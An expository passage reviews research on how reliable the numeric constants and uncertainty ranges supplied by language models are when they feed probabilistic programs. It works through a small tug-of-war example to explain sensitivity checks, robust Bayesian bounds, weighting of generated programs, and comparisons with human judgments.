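Numbers also differ in what they describe. A prior probability describes how common something is, like Kay's 0.5 chance of being strong. An effect size describes how much one thing changes another. For instance, when Kay tries, being strong raises the chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.9. A noise level describes how much results vary when everything else in the program stays the same, such as the 0.1 chance that a strong Kay who tries still loses. Counts can support a prior, but an effect size needs a comparison, and a noise level needs repeated results under similar conditions.

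If the prior odds that Kay is strong are too low by a factor of three, the posterior odds are also too low by a factor of three, however many matches Kay has lost. But an error in the chance of losing compounds with every match. If a strong Kay really loses 40% of matches, not 22%, each loss multiplies the error in the odds by 1.8 (0.40/0.22), so five losses make the odds wrong by a factor of 20.

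### Filling in eighty published networks

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task much like choosing constants for a program. They took eighty published Bayes nets from fields such as healthcare and finance. Each variable in a Bayes net has a table with its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly affect it. They gave models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the variables and the arrows between them, and asked the models to fill in the tables.

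The researchers asked the language models either for all the probabilities in a row of the table at once or for each outcome's probability separately. They rescaled the separate answers to add up to 1, so that 0.6 and 0.2 would become 0.75 and 0.25. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the models' answers were closer to the published tables than were random numbers, equal probabilities for every outcome, or estimates from the probabilities the models assign to their next words.

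The models' estimates therefore contain some information about how likely things are, but equal probabilities are easy to beat because they give a rare disease a 50% chance. People who build these networks often rely on expert judgment when data is scarce, so a comparison with the published tables partly tests whether the models' estimates match expert judgment. Some of the networks may also have been in the models' training data.

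Nafar and colleagues also combined the models' answers with data:

p = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

The combined estimate is (αq + c)/(α + n), where q is the language model's probability, c is the number of times the outcome occurred in n observations, and α is the number of observations the model's probability should count for. If q is 0.2, α is 10, and the outcome occurred in 2 of 5 cases, the estimate is (2 + 2)/15, or 0.27, between the model's 0.2 and the data's 0.4. This method gave better tables than starting from equal probabilities, and it still helped when there was plenty of data. An everyday program usually has no data, so it uses the language model's probability uncorrected.

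### How many observations a guess is worth

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, measured the value of such guesses as an equivalent number of observations. They asked models for 178 statistics from a health survey, a company finance database and job advertisements. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. Because the researchers combined the conditions at random, few of the answers are likely to have appeared in training data.

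Each language model gave a probability distribution for the statistic, and the researchers compared the distribution's mean with an estimate from a few randomly chosen real records. Across six models from 2024 and 2025, the model's guess was about as accurate as an estimate from five records. Five records is a small sample, since if athletes pulled a muscle in 5% of matches, five observations would include no injuries 77% of the time.

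The value also depended on the subject. This is how often the guess from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was closer to the truth than the estimate from real records:

| Subject | Against 5 records | Against 30 records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 74% | 38% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Jobs | 37% | 9% |

The result for company finance probably stays the same because a few enormous deals can make the average of even 30 records unreliable as an estimate of the overall average. The guesses were more useful when combined with data. With the same records, starting from o4-mini's distribution gave a better estimate than starting from an uninformative one in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the subject and the number of records.

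Language models' knowledge of human behaviour is even more uneven. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates how many observations a conventional machine-learning algorithm needs to predict as well as a language model. For home ownership, the algorithm needed at least 590. For smoking, the researchers couldn't rule out that an algorithm trained on a single observation would do better than the language model. A program that used the language model's numbers for both would not show this difference in reliability.

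### Ranges that are too narrow

A language model could protect its users from bad guesses by giving wide ranges when it has little information. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this by asking eleven of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. One question was what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. Each model had to give a best estimate and a range meant to contain the true value with 95% probability.

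The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort widened the ranges but did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage. Web search made the answers worse overall, though that test was small.

The researchers could correct the ranges by comparing some of the answers with the truth and widening the rest to match. They say the ranges need to expand two to five times, but their formula adds that multiple of the original width on each side of the estimate, so the corrected ranges are four to ten times as wide. The correction also requires at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject, and such questions are hard to find about injured shoulders and energy drinks.

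The errors don't all go in one direction, so a simple adjustment wouldn't fix them. For percentages from the health survey, Hobor and colleagues found that the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. Renda and colleagues used data from the same survey and their other two sources, and found that models tended to overestimate. They also found that the models' confidence was a useful guide to accuracy for health but not reliably for finance or jobs.

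Most synthesised programs give each constant a single value, such as the 0.7 for an injured shoulder, as if it were known exactly. A programmer could write `uniform(0.5, 0.95)` instead and have the engine draw a different value in each run. That would represent some of the uncertainty, but the ends of the range would also be invented, and the results above suggest that a language model would often put them too close together.

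### Why asking again doesn't help

Asking a language model several times and averaging its answers may achieve little, and Zou and Liu (2026) show why in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* They studied regression, which predicts an outcome such as a house price by adding up features, each multiplied by a coefficient. With only 20 houses, the data leave the coefficients very uncertain, so a language model's guesses might help. They asked for a best guess and a standard deviation for each coefficient, then compared the resulting predictions with those of the best standard method that starts from zero.

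They used Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and designed several tests to find out whether the models were just remembering the data:

- They hid the names of the features. Claude then guessed zero for every coefficient, so any benefit must have come from the names.
- They used New York house sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent to be in the training data. With 20 sales, Gemini's guesses reduced the prediction error by 5.8%. The advantage had disappeared by 100 sales.
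- They gave the New York columns neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong ones. Gemini's guesses followed the descriptions in all 20 arrangements.

The guesses therefore contain knowledge that doesn't depend on having seen these particular sales. But they are wrong in much the same way each time. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, reworded prompts and the two companies' models, except in one test where the correlation between the two models was 0.89. Averaging 20 draws from Gemini was no more accurate than using one. On the diabetes data, both were 0.72 away from the best available coefficients.

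Some of this correlation reflects shared ignorance, since two models that guessed zero for everything would have perfectly correlated errors. But Zou and Liu also found that on data with closely related features, much of the correlation came from a specific mistake. Homes with more bedrooms tend to be larger and more expensive, but among homes of the same size, an extra bedroom may add little to the price. The models tended to report the first effect, while a regression coefficient measures the second. Telling Gemini to hold the other features fixed, and giving it the correlations between them, barely helped.

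A probabilistic program would make the same mistake if it counted the canoe racer Taylor's inexperience twice, once for each of two related facts.

Zou and Liu prove that if such guesses share a bias, combining them as if they were independent makes the average settle on the wrong value while the calculated uncertainty keeps shrinking. Independent errors tend to cancel out, so it is reasonable to become more confident with more guesses, but adding guesses doesn't remove a shared bias.

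Suppose an injured athlete pulls at 0.85 of normal strength, but a language model repeatedly estimates about 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A 95% range from one estimate is roughly 0.50 to 0.90, which contains the true value. If we treat 20 such estimates as independent, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.10/√20, or 0.022, and the range narrows to 0.66 to 0.74, well below the true value. On the diabetes data, 90% ranges from this method contained 76% of the coefficients with one draw and 10% with twenty.

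The Model Synthesis Architecture avoids the worst of this because it mixes the answers from its ten programs, which keeps their spread. The method in the theorem instead narrows the range with each new answer. But mixing doesn't remove a bias that all ten programs share, so an overseer who sees them use similar numbers should treat the agreement as little more evidence than one program would provide.

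### Directions are more reliable than sizes

To see how useful the guesses are more generally, Zou and Liu tested guesses from Gemini on 18 further problems, chosen by a rule they fixed before retrieving any candidate datasets. With 20 training examples, the guesses improved predictions on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. On eight, the results ranged from 1.2% better to 3.7% worse. On the other four, the guesses increased the error by 9% to 57%. The largest increase was on a simulated pollen dataset whose description didn't match how the numbers were produced. The overall result counted as "partial" under criteria Zou and Liu had set beforehand.

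Results were more encouraging on three problems in which formulas determine the true coefficients, such as the pressure drop in a pipe. The prompt described each setting without giving the formula. Gemini got the direction of every real effect right and gave every irrelevant variable a coefficient of exactly zero, but it often got the sizes of the real effects wrong.

The guesses were also coarse, with 98% of those in the main datasets being multiples of 0.05, as are the 0.05, 0.7 and 1.3 in the sports programs. This suggests that the assumption in those programs that an injured shoulder makes an athlete weaker is more trustworthy than the exact figure of 0.7.

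### In defence of invented numbers

People use rough numbers too. A human author invented all six numbers in Kay's program, and researchers chose the 10% chance of laziness in the tug-of-war model. Zou and Liu point out that human experts can also be overconfident. If the aim is to reason roughly as well as a thoughtful person, it would be unreasonable to require measured values for every constant.

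Leaving a number out is also an assumption, because a program that ignores Kay's injury in effect multiplies Kay's strength by 1. If the true factor is 0.85, then 0.7 and 1 are equally far from it, but 0.7 at least lowers Kay's strength. For a more serious injury, 0.7 would be much closer than 1. A rough number is often better than assuming no effect, provided that it gets the direction right and doesn't greatly overstate the effect.

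Writing a number down also lets people dispute it. A reader who thinks an energy drink adds 5%, not 30%, can change 1.3 to 1.05 and run the program again. Direct judgment may exaggerate the drink's effect just as much, but it gives the reader nothing so specific to correct. Being able to change a number only helps if somebody notices it and has a reason to prefer another. A longer program can contain dozens of constants, and few readers will question them all.

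These are good arguments for using invented numbers, but they don't justify taking the resulting probabilities at face value. If the inputs are rough, an answer of 0.23 may mean little more than "probably not".

### From statistics to everyday scenes

None of these studies tested constants in stories about everyday life. The biggest difference is that their questions have recorded correct answers. Kay is fictional, so nobody can measure Kay's shoulder. We can only judge a number in a fictional scene by whether it is plausible for people in general or whether it leads to the conclusions readers would draw.

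Everyday subjects could be easier for language models. Hobor and colleagues found that models did better on widely discussed topics than on specialised health data, and people write more about tiredness and sore shoulders than about blood mercury levels. But frequent discussion doesn't necessarily provide good numbers, because people who write that a sore shoulder makes it harder to pull a rope rarely say by how much.

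The way a language model is asked for numbers could also affect how good they are. In these studies, researchers asked specifically for estimates, and often for reasoning as well. In a program pipeline, the model writes its constants along with a lot of other code. Those constants may be less accurate as a result, but nobody seems to have compared the two situations directly.

The finding about shared errors seems likely to apply to everyday constants too, because its causes aren't specific to regression. A model draws on the same training text and tends to produce the same round numbers whether it is writing about house prices or tug-of-war. The Model Synthesis Architecture's simulated people also varied less than real people did, which fits this explanation. But the finding hasn't been tested on everyday constants, and Zou and Liu didn't measure the correlation between two leading models.

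Newer models will probably give better numbers. Hobor and colleagues found that more capable models were more accurate, and all the models in these studies are older than the best ones of late 2026. Even so, the best coverage in their study was less than half the stated level.

A wrong number matters only if the answer depends on it. In Kay's story, the commentator reports the injury, so the condition makes that injury certain regardless of the 0.05. Lowering the 0.05 to 0.005 would only make other injuries less likely, which may hardly change the prediction for Kay's next match. Changing the 0.7 would directly affect how hard Kay pulls in that match. A sensitivity check can show which of the two numbers is more important to get right.

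## Testing how far an answer depends on the numbers and the model

A sensitivity check changes a number or an assumption in a program and measures how far the answer moves. Kay's program is small enough to check by hand. Let p be the prior probability that Kay is strong and s the chance that Kay is slack in a match. A strong Kay loses with probability 0.1 + 0.6s and a weak Kay with probability 0.7 + 0.2s, so after one loss

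odds that Kay is strong = p/(1 − p) × (0.1 + 0.6s)/(0.7 + 0.2s)

With the original values, p = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the odds are 0.30 and the probability is 0.23.

### Changing one number

If the slackness rate could plausibly be anything from 0.05 to 0.5, the answer ranges from 0.15 to 0.33, so Kay is probably weak whichever value is right. Even if Kay never tried, the answer would only reach 0.44. The prior matters more, but it must exceed about 0.77 to raise the answer above one half.

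Moving each of the six numbers by 0.1, with the other five fixed, shows which ones deserve attention:

| Number | Original value | Answer if 0.1 lower | Answer if 0.1 higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kay is strong | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Kay is slack | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Wins if strong and trying | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Wins if strong and slack | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Wins if weak and trying | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
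| Wins if weak and slack | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

An overseer with little time should ask about the prior and about how often a strong player wins when trying, since the remaining number hardly affects the answer.

One can also start from the conclusion and work out how far a number would have to move to overturn it. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) describes a tool, SamIam, that does this for Bayes nets. In the paper's example, people are reported to be leaving a building but there is no smoke, and the network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone tampered with the fire alarm. An expert thinks it should be at least 0.65. SamIam finds that either raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 or lowering the chance of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 would achieve this. No single change to the numbers for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving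 would be enough.

Changing any one of three numbers far enough can move the answer for Kay past one half. The prior probability that a player like Kay is strong would have to be above 77%, or strong players who try would have to win less than 25% of matches, or weak players who try would have to win more than 95%. A reader can dismiss the last two because either would make weak players who try better than strong players who try. A person then only has to judge whether more than 77% of players like Kay could be strong.

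### Changing two numbers together

Changing only the prior to 0.7 gives a 0.41 probability that Kay is strong, and changing only the slackness rate to 0.5 gives 0.33. Changing both gives 0.54. An overseer who tested each number separately would conclude that Kay is probably weak even if one number is wrong, and would miss that Kay is probably strong if both are.

For the probability that Kay is strong to reach one half, the odds have to grow by a factor of 3.36. The higher prior multiplies them by 2.33 and the higher slackness rate by 1.68. Neither change is enough alone, but together they multiply the odds by 3.92. The overseer could therefore have predicted this reversal from separate checks by recording the two factors and multiplying them.

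That shortcut fails when the effect of one number depends on the value of another. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, give an example with two medical tests and a disease. Changing either test's rate of positive results alone barely affects the probability of disease (the slopes are 0.015 and 0.060), but raising both rates together increases it steeply.

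They recommend treating all the uncertain numbers as random at once and dividing up the resulting variance in the answer. A number's Sobol index is the share of that variance it accounts for alone, and its total index also includes the share from its interactions with other numbers. If the prior is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7 and the slackness rate 0.2 or 0.5, the prior accounts for 73% of the variance in Kay's answer, the slackness rate for 27%, and their interaction for less than 1%. Kay's reversal therefore comes from the two numbers' separate effects adding up. A number with a small total index can be set to any reasonable constant, which would save an overseer work in a long program.

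Testing every group of numbers quickly becomes impractical, because thirty constants form more than a billion groups. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) reports a method that finds the best combined change within one probability table with little more computation than changing a single number. Changes spread over several tables take more computation, and Kay's prior and slackness rate are in different tables.

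### What a bound on the odds can rule out

Chan and Darwiche also prove a limit that holds for any Bayes net. If one changes a probability for a yes-or-no variable, the log odds of an answer move no further than the log odds of that probability:

|change in ln odds(answer)| ≤ |change in ln odds(number)|

When the number is the prior of the very thing the query asks about, the two changes are equal.

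Applying the bound requires no further inference. Raising the slackness rate from 0.2 to 0.45 multiplies its odds by 3.27, which is less than the factor of 3.36 needed to reverse Kay's answer, so no rate between those values can reverse it. The bound is conservative here, since the exact calculation showed that no slackness rate can reverse the answer. Chan and Darwiche's method finds the exact changes for every number in a network in about the time it takes to answer a simple query.

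The bound also shows why small probabilities need care. Changing 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the odds, while changing 0.50 to 0.51 raises them by 4%. An answer is most sensitive when it is near 0.5 and depends on a probability near 0 or 1. Answers close to 0 or 1 change little in absolute terms, which may explain why some earlier experiments found diagnostic networks so robust. But the theorem covers only probabilities. The 0.7 that scales an injured athlete's strength is a multiplier and has no odds, so a program like that needs another method.

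### Intervals instead of single answers

Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The most direct approach is to replace each number with a set of acceptable values and report the lowest and highest posterior that those sets allow.

*Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (Cozman, 2013) explains how to compute such bounds. The lowest and highest answers always occur when each number is at one end of its range, so it is enough to run the program with every combination of these endpoints. If each of Kay's six numbers may be off by 0.1 in either direction, there are 64 combinations, and the answer lies between 0.05 and 0.46. "Kay is probably weak" therefore still holds if all six numbers are off by as much as 0.1. Thirty uncertain numbers would require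 about a billion runs, so Cozman also develops approximations.

The interval depends on which assumptions stay fixed. Cozman distinguishes bounds that keep the network's independence assumptions from bounds that allow any joint distribution within the stated ranges. If the slackness rate is between 0.05 and 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the first kind gives 0.15 to 0.33. The second kind gives 0.10 to 0.50, because it also allows populations in which only strong players slack or only weak players do. Assuming that strength and slackness are independent therefore keeps the answer low as much as any of the numbers do.

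*Posterior Belief Assessment* (2015) objects that a robust analysis doesn't establish what to believe unless the answer is practically the same under every choice. An interval as wide as 0.05 to 0.46 is enough to decide whether to accept an even-odds bet that Kay is weak, but it is little help in setting a price for the bet.

A narrow interval can also mislead. An analyst might vary the mean and spread of the bell curve for athletes' strength and find that the answer hardly changes, but every prior in that family is still a bell curve. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) warns that such families make strong assumptions, especially about extreme values, that limited knowledge can't justify. It proves that the same kind of analysis can find robustness within a small family but severe fragility when only a finite number of facts about the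 prior are fixed and everything else can vary. Because that result concerns continuous quantities and extremely permissive sets of priors, it is more a reason to choose the family carefully than a prediction that the answer for any particular story will be fragile.

### Running the program without its observations

In prior predictive simulation, one removes the conditions, runs the program forward many times and checks whether the simulated situations are believable. This requires no inference, so it takes less computation and runs quickly even when the program includes a very rare observation. The earlier calculation that about 19% of four-athlete matches would include a pulled shoulder was a check of this kind, and it suggested that the 0.05 probability per athlete was too high.

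This check works best for gross errors, because two programs can generate almost the same results and still support different explanations of them. Kay wins 52% of matches in the original program and 48% in the version with a prior of 0.7 and a slackness rate of 0.5. Both rates look reasonable for an ordinary player. Over two matches, Kay loses both in 30% of runs in either version. Kay wins both in 34% of runs in the original and 26% in the other version, but few readers would know which is more realistic. Yet after one loss, the probability that Kay is strong is 0.23 in the original and 0.54 in the other version.

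Statistical tests have a similar weakness. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, used simulated data to test whether programs were equivalent. The test always distinguished very different models, but at every sample size tried, it rarely distinguished a normal distribution from one with slightly heavier tails.

### Tools that do the checking

Several tools automate sensitivity checks for probabilistic programs. Huang, Wang and Misailovic, in *PSense*, describe a system that adds an unknown error ε to each number in turn and derives a formula for the effect on the answer. Applied to Kay's slackness rate, this method would give

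P(strong | loss) = (0.22 + 0.6ε)/(0.96 + 0.8ε)

PSense can then find the largest ε that keeps the change in the answer below a limit the user sets. In tests on 66 programs with 357 parameters, it found exact formulas for most of them, typically in well under a minute. In principle, the method could vary all the parameters together, but the algebra software it uses can't simplify the resulting expressions.

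Continuous distributions are also difficult for PSense. *AquaSense* (Zhou, Huang and Misailovic) avoids the hardest integrals by dividing continuous quantities into small intervals. On 12 programs, AquaSense handled all 45 parameters, while PSense handled 11. For 31 of the 34 continuous parameters, AquaSense's error was below 5% within 40 seconds. Handling continuous distributions matters for the sports programs, which give athletes continuous strengths. However, AquaSense accepts Stan and Pyro but not WebPPL, so using it would require translating the programs first. Loops without a fixed limit have been another obstacle, and *Automated Sensitivity Analysis for Probabilistic Loops* (2023) presents a method for them.

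An alternative is to change a number and run the program again. PSense can do this by translating the comparison into WebPPL, but Huang and colleagues caution that sampling is imprecise for small changes. Raising Kay's slackness rate from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the exact answer from 0.229 to 0.250, a difference of 0.021. With 1,000 kept runs for each version, the standard error of that difference is about 0.019, so the change would be hard to tell from chance. Kay's program can use enumeration instead, but a longer program would need many more runs.

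### Who chooses the range

All these methods except prior predictive simulation need someone to decide which changes are plausible. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* calls the set of priors the key input of the approach. In AquaSense, the user or a simple heuristic sets the range.

In a program pipeline, the easiest test would be to ask the language model for a range along with each number. If it proposes 0.15 to 0.25 for Kay's slackness, the answer varies only from 0.21 to 0.25. That small variation is evidence that the answer is reliable only if the range is better founded than the original guess of 0.2. Earlier results showed that language models' ranges are often too narrow, and Zou and Liu found that their coverage varied from 0.10 to 1.00 depending on the problem. Zou and Liu could reduce the harm from a wrong best guess by letting data determine how much to trust it, but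 an everyday story has no such data.

The range should therefore come from a source other than the model that wrote the number. Asking another language model helps only a little, because different models' errors are strongly correlated. Where possible, it's better to compute the value at which the conclusion reverses and ask a person whether the true value could be past it. "Could more than 77% of such players be strong?" is easier to answer than "What is the range of plausible priors?", and the person can answer it without seeing the model's guess.

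### Weighting whole programs

So far the program's structure has stayed the same while its numbers changed. A language model can also write many different programs for one problem, and then someone has to decide how much each should count. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, proposes weighting each program by how well it predicts the data. The user describes the problem in ordinary language, supplies data and states what to predict. The method then has three steps:

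1. A language model writes many programs from the description without seeing the data values.
2. The inference engine runs each program on the data. Programs that don't compile drop out.
3. The method averages the answers, giving more weight to programs that made the observed data more probable.

With t for the description, x for the data, z for the unknown quantity and mₙ for the nth program, the answer is

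p(z | x, t) ≈ Σₙ wₙ × p(z | x, mₙ), where wₙ = p(x | mₙ) / Σₖ p(x | mₖ)

The quantity p(x | mₙ) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that program mₙ assigned to the data x before conditioning on it. The language model's tendency to write some kinds of program more often than others also affects the weighting, because a kind that it writes a hundred times is counted a hundred times.

In one of Domke's examples, a user has recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and asks how likely rain is tomorrow. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 1,024 programs. Many treated the days as independent and gave answers near 0.36, the overall share of rainy days. Others let each day depend on the one before and gave answers near 0.67. The plain average of the working programs' answers was 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, because nearly all the weight went to a single program that linked several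 days.

In another example, the number of similar programs determined the answer. A coin came straight from the US Mint and landed heads 14 times in 20. Two programs got a weight of about 0.036 each, but several hundred others, which assumed an almost perfectly fair coin, got about 0.0032 each and together outweighed them. Direct calculation gives 14 heads nearly the same probability, to within 5%, under both kinds of program, so the elevenfold difference in weight seems to come from the way the implementation estimated the scores.

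The method also takes a lot of computation. Writing 1,024 programs took 10 to 15 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, not counting inference. For a harder problem about gold in a metal rod, only about 1% of the 16,384 programs ran with the smaller of two datasets.

### The same model with two weights

Xu raises a related objection to the scores. A model's exact marginal likelihood doesn't depend on how its code is written, but it is usually too hard to compute. Domke's implementation uses a lower bound instead, and the gap between that bound and the exact value can depend on how the code is written.

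The standard example is a model of the effects of a programme in eight schools. One version draws each school's effect directly from a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread. The other draws a value from a standard bell curve, multiplies it by the spread and adds the mean. The two versions describe the same model, but under a common approximation one got 6.1 times the weight of the other. Under the procedure Domke's system actually uses, the ratio was 1.9 for eight schools and 8.9 for a synthetic problem with 64 groups. In a wider set of tests with the common approximation, the ratio reached 31.9, and in some cases the other version got more weight.

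The difference can change which model ranks highest. Xu compared the disadvantaged version with nine simpler models. All nine had worse exact scores, but eight ranked above it. Language models also differ in which version they tend to write. Across 360 programs from six language models, GPT-4o mini always used the first version when it wrote either, Claude Opus 5 never did, and GPT-5.5 used it about half the time. A hypothesis's weight therefore depends partly on which language model wrote it.

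Xu's repair generates alternative versions of a model from known templates, checks that each is equivalent and keeps the best score. This put the eight-schools model back above all eight rivals, but it works only for the kinds of rewriting the templates cover. The tests didn't include models with discrete hidden variables, such as Kay's strength. The problem doesn't arise for a program as small as the one about Kay, because enumeration gives the marginal likelihood exactly.

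### When no candidate is right

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, including Domke, object to weighting models by marginal likelihood in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026). These weights make most sense if one of the candidate models is true. If all are wrong, the weight still tends to concentrate on the least wrong one, which hides how uncertain the choice was.

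Their alternative, stacking, leaves out each observation in turn, has every program predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights that give the mixture of programs the highest total log score on these predictions. A penalty keeps the weights from moving too far from the original ones.

The researchers tried both rules on predicting losses from wildfires, inland floods and hurricanes in US counties, with 20 counties to learn from and 10 held out. The original rule gave one program at least 99.8% of the weight on every task. Stacking gave the leading program between 59% and 76%. Predictions on the held-out counties were about equally good:

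| Hazard | Top weight, original rule | Top weight, stacking | Score, original rule | Score, stacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Higher scores are better. The identical flood scores suggest that the two programs sharing the weight made nearly the same predictions. If so, spreading the weight between them revealed no real disagreement. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the new weights represent the true uncertainty. On this evidence, stacking makes the reported answer more modest but no more accurate.

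### Three or four observations

Domke's examples have at least 20 observations, but an everyday story may have three or four. With so few, weighting the two versions of Kay's program by how well they predict the loss gives almost the same result as a plain average. The original gives the loss a probability of 0.48, and the version with more strong players and more slackness gives it 0.52. Weighting their answers of 0.23 and 0.54 by these probabilities yields 0.39, while a plain average yields 0.38. More matches don't help much, since over four matches no sequence of wins and losses is more than about twice as probable under one version as under the other.

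Weighting can also favor a program for the wrong reason, because people often mention a detail when it is unusual. If one program gives a pulled shoulder a probability of 0.05 and an otherwise identical one gives it 0.005, the report of Kay's injury makes the first program count ten times as much. But the report is weak evidence of how common such injuries are, because the commentator chose to mention this one.

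The formula is also hard to apply to the Model Synthesis Architecture, because it compares probabilities of the same data, and each of the architecture's simulated people translates the story separately. If one program conditions on a lack of sleep and another on both a lack of sleep and visible exhaustion, the second will tend to get a lower score because it conditions on more observations. Stacking would require predicting each sentence from the others, and a story's sentences aren't interchangeable the way counties are. For short stories, showing the separate answers and the assumptions that divide them is probably more useful than calculating weights.

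### Robust answers can still be wrong

All these checks measure robustness, which is how little an answer changes under the alternatives someone tried. A robust answer can still be wrong if those alternatives all leave out something that matters. Suppose Kay's opponent was a champion who beats strong and weak players alike 95% of the time. The loss is then no evidence about Kay's strength, and the right answer is 0.5. The interval from 0.05 to 0.46 allowed for errors in all six numbers, but it excludes 0.5 because the program has no variable for the opponent. Comparing more programs would not reveal this omission if they all shared it.

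A correct answer can also be fragile. Suppose a club's records show that 70% of its players are strong, and that strong and weak players alike are slack in half their matches. If a player picked at random from the club then loses a match, the probability that the player is strong is 0.54, provided the program's chances of winning are right for that club. If only 65% of the players were strong, it would be 0.48. Someone who needs to know whether the probability is above one half should check the club's records, since more runs or more programs wouldn't settle it.

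## Fit to human judgment: program pipelines against direct answers

How well a system's answers match people's is separate from how often they are right. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people to complete short everyday stories. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, but people often get this wrong. Overall, people chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 4 12B, a small model, matched people's answers best but was right only 61% of the time.

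A system that matched people perfectly would copy their mistakes. A close match supports a theory of how people reason and helps predict what they will conclude, but it is weak evidence that the answers are true. Still, many everyday questions have no recorded answer. Nobody can measure the strength of a fictional character like Kay, so human judgment is often the only standard available for such stories.

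### The Model Olympics

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* tests the Model Synthesis Architecture on the Model Olympics, a set of stories about three sports. Tug-of-war comes from the earlier studies with hand-written programs, so a language model may have seen similar problems in its training data. Canoe racing works in nearly the same way, with strength and effort determining speed, but the researchers were confident that no such problems had been published. Biathlon has shooting accuracy in place of effort.

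Each vignette describes the sport and then reports some results. In one tug-of-war vignette, Peyton teams up with Avery, Blake and Casey in turn and loses each time to the other two, so a reader will probably conclude that Peyton is weak. For each sport, the researchers drew six patterns of results at random from a set of 16, some of which included an upset.

Eight questions follow each vignette. Three ask how strong particular athletes are, three ask how much effort they made in one match (or how accurately they shot), and two ask who would win a new match and by how much. The questions overlap to test whether the answers are consistent. Someone who rates Peyton as very weak, for instance, shouldn't also expect Peyton to win easily against a strong opponent. People answered each question with five clicks on a scale, spreading them further apart when they were less sure.

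| Experiment | What the vignette explains | Vignettes | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How each variable varies and how they combine | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | Only which variables matter | 18, with the same results | 80 |
| 3 | As in 2, plus a new detail from another participant | 9, without biathlon | 20 |

For the third experiment, 20 other people wrote 81 comments like the one about Kay's shoulder, and the researchers chose nine. They dropped comments that were longer than a sentence, seemed to be written by a language model, or hadn't moved the writer's own prediction in the requested direction. Of the rest, they kept ones about a single athlete and a single event or fact.

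In all three experiments, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the programs and WebPPL computed the answers. The researchers compared these answers with the same language model's direct judgments, given either immediately or after chain-of-thought reasoning. For the first two experiments, they also wrote a program for each sport by hand. They could not use these hand-written programs in the third experiment because the programs had no variables for injuries or energy drinks.

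### Two measures of fit

The first measure is R-squared, the square of the correlation between people's average answers and the model's average answers. It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model reproduces the relative differences between questions, but it doesn't measure whether those differences are the right size. If people's averages on three questions are 20, 50 and 80 and a model's are 45, 50 and 55, R-squared is 1, although the model's averages stay much closer to 50.

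The second measure, Wasserstein distance, compares whole distributions. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. A lower distance means a closer fit. Suppose half of people's clicks are at 20 and half at 80, while a model puts all its probability at 50. Both averages are 50, but all of the probability has to move 30 points, so the distance is 30.

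The researchers pooled all participants' clicks before computing the distance. Pooling hides whether participants disagree with each other or are each uncertain, which matters for graded inference. If half the participants are sure of 20 and the other half are sure of 80, their pooled clicks look the same as if every participant were torn between the two. A small distance therefore shows that a model reproduces the spread of answers in a group, but not that it is as uncertain as a typical member.

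### Where the programs did better

In all three experiments, the synthesised programs' average answers correlated well with people's, generally about as well as one random half of the participants correlated with the other. The Wasserstein distances between the programs' answers and people's were also close to those between the two halves. In the first two experiments, the synthesised programs fitted people's answers about as well as the hand-written ones did.

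Programs had a larger advantage over direct judgment in canoe racing than in tug-of-war, though the two sports have almost the same causal structure. This could be because Llama had partly memorised how people answer tug-of-war problems. In biathlon, programs and direct judgment matched people's answers about equally well. The researchers point out that participants consistently said they didn't know the sport, whereas Llama probably did, whether or not it was writing a program. If they are right, the tie reflects participants' unfamiliarity with biathlon as much as any strength of direct judgment.

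The gap was largest in the third experiment, where each vignette had a new detail such as a pulled muscle. This result matters most for the theory, because older models of this kind can't handle a variable that their author didn't foresee.

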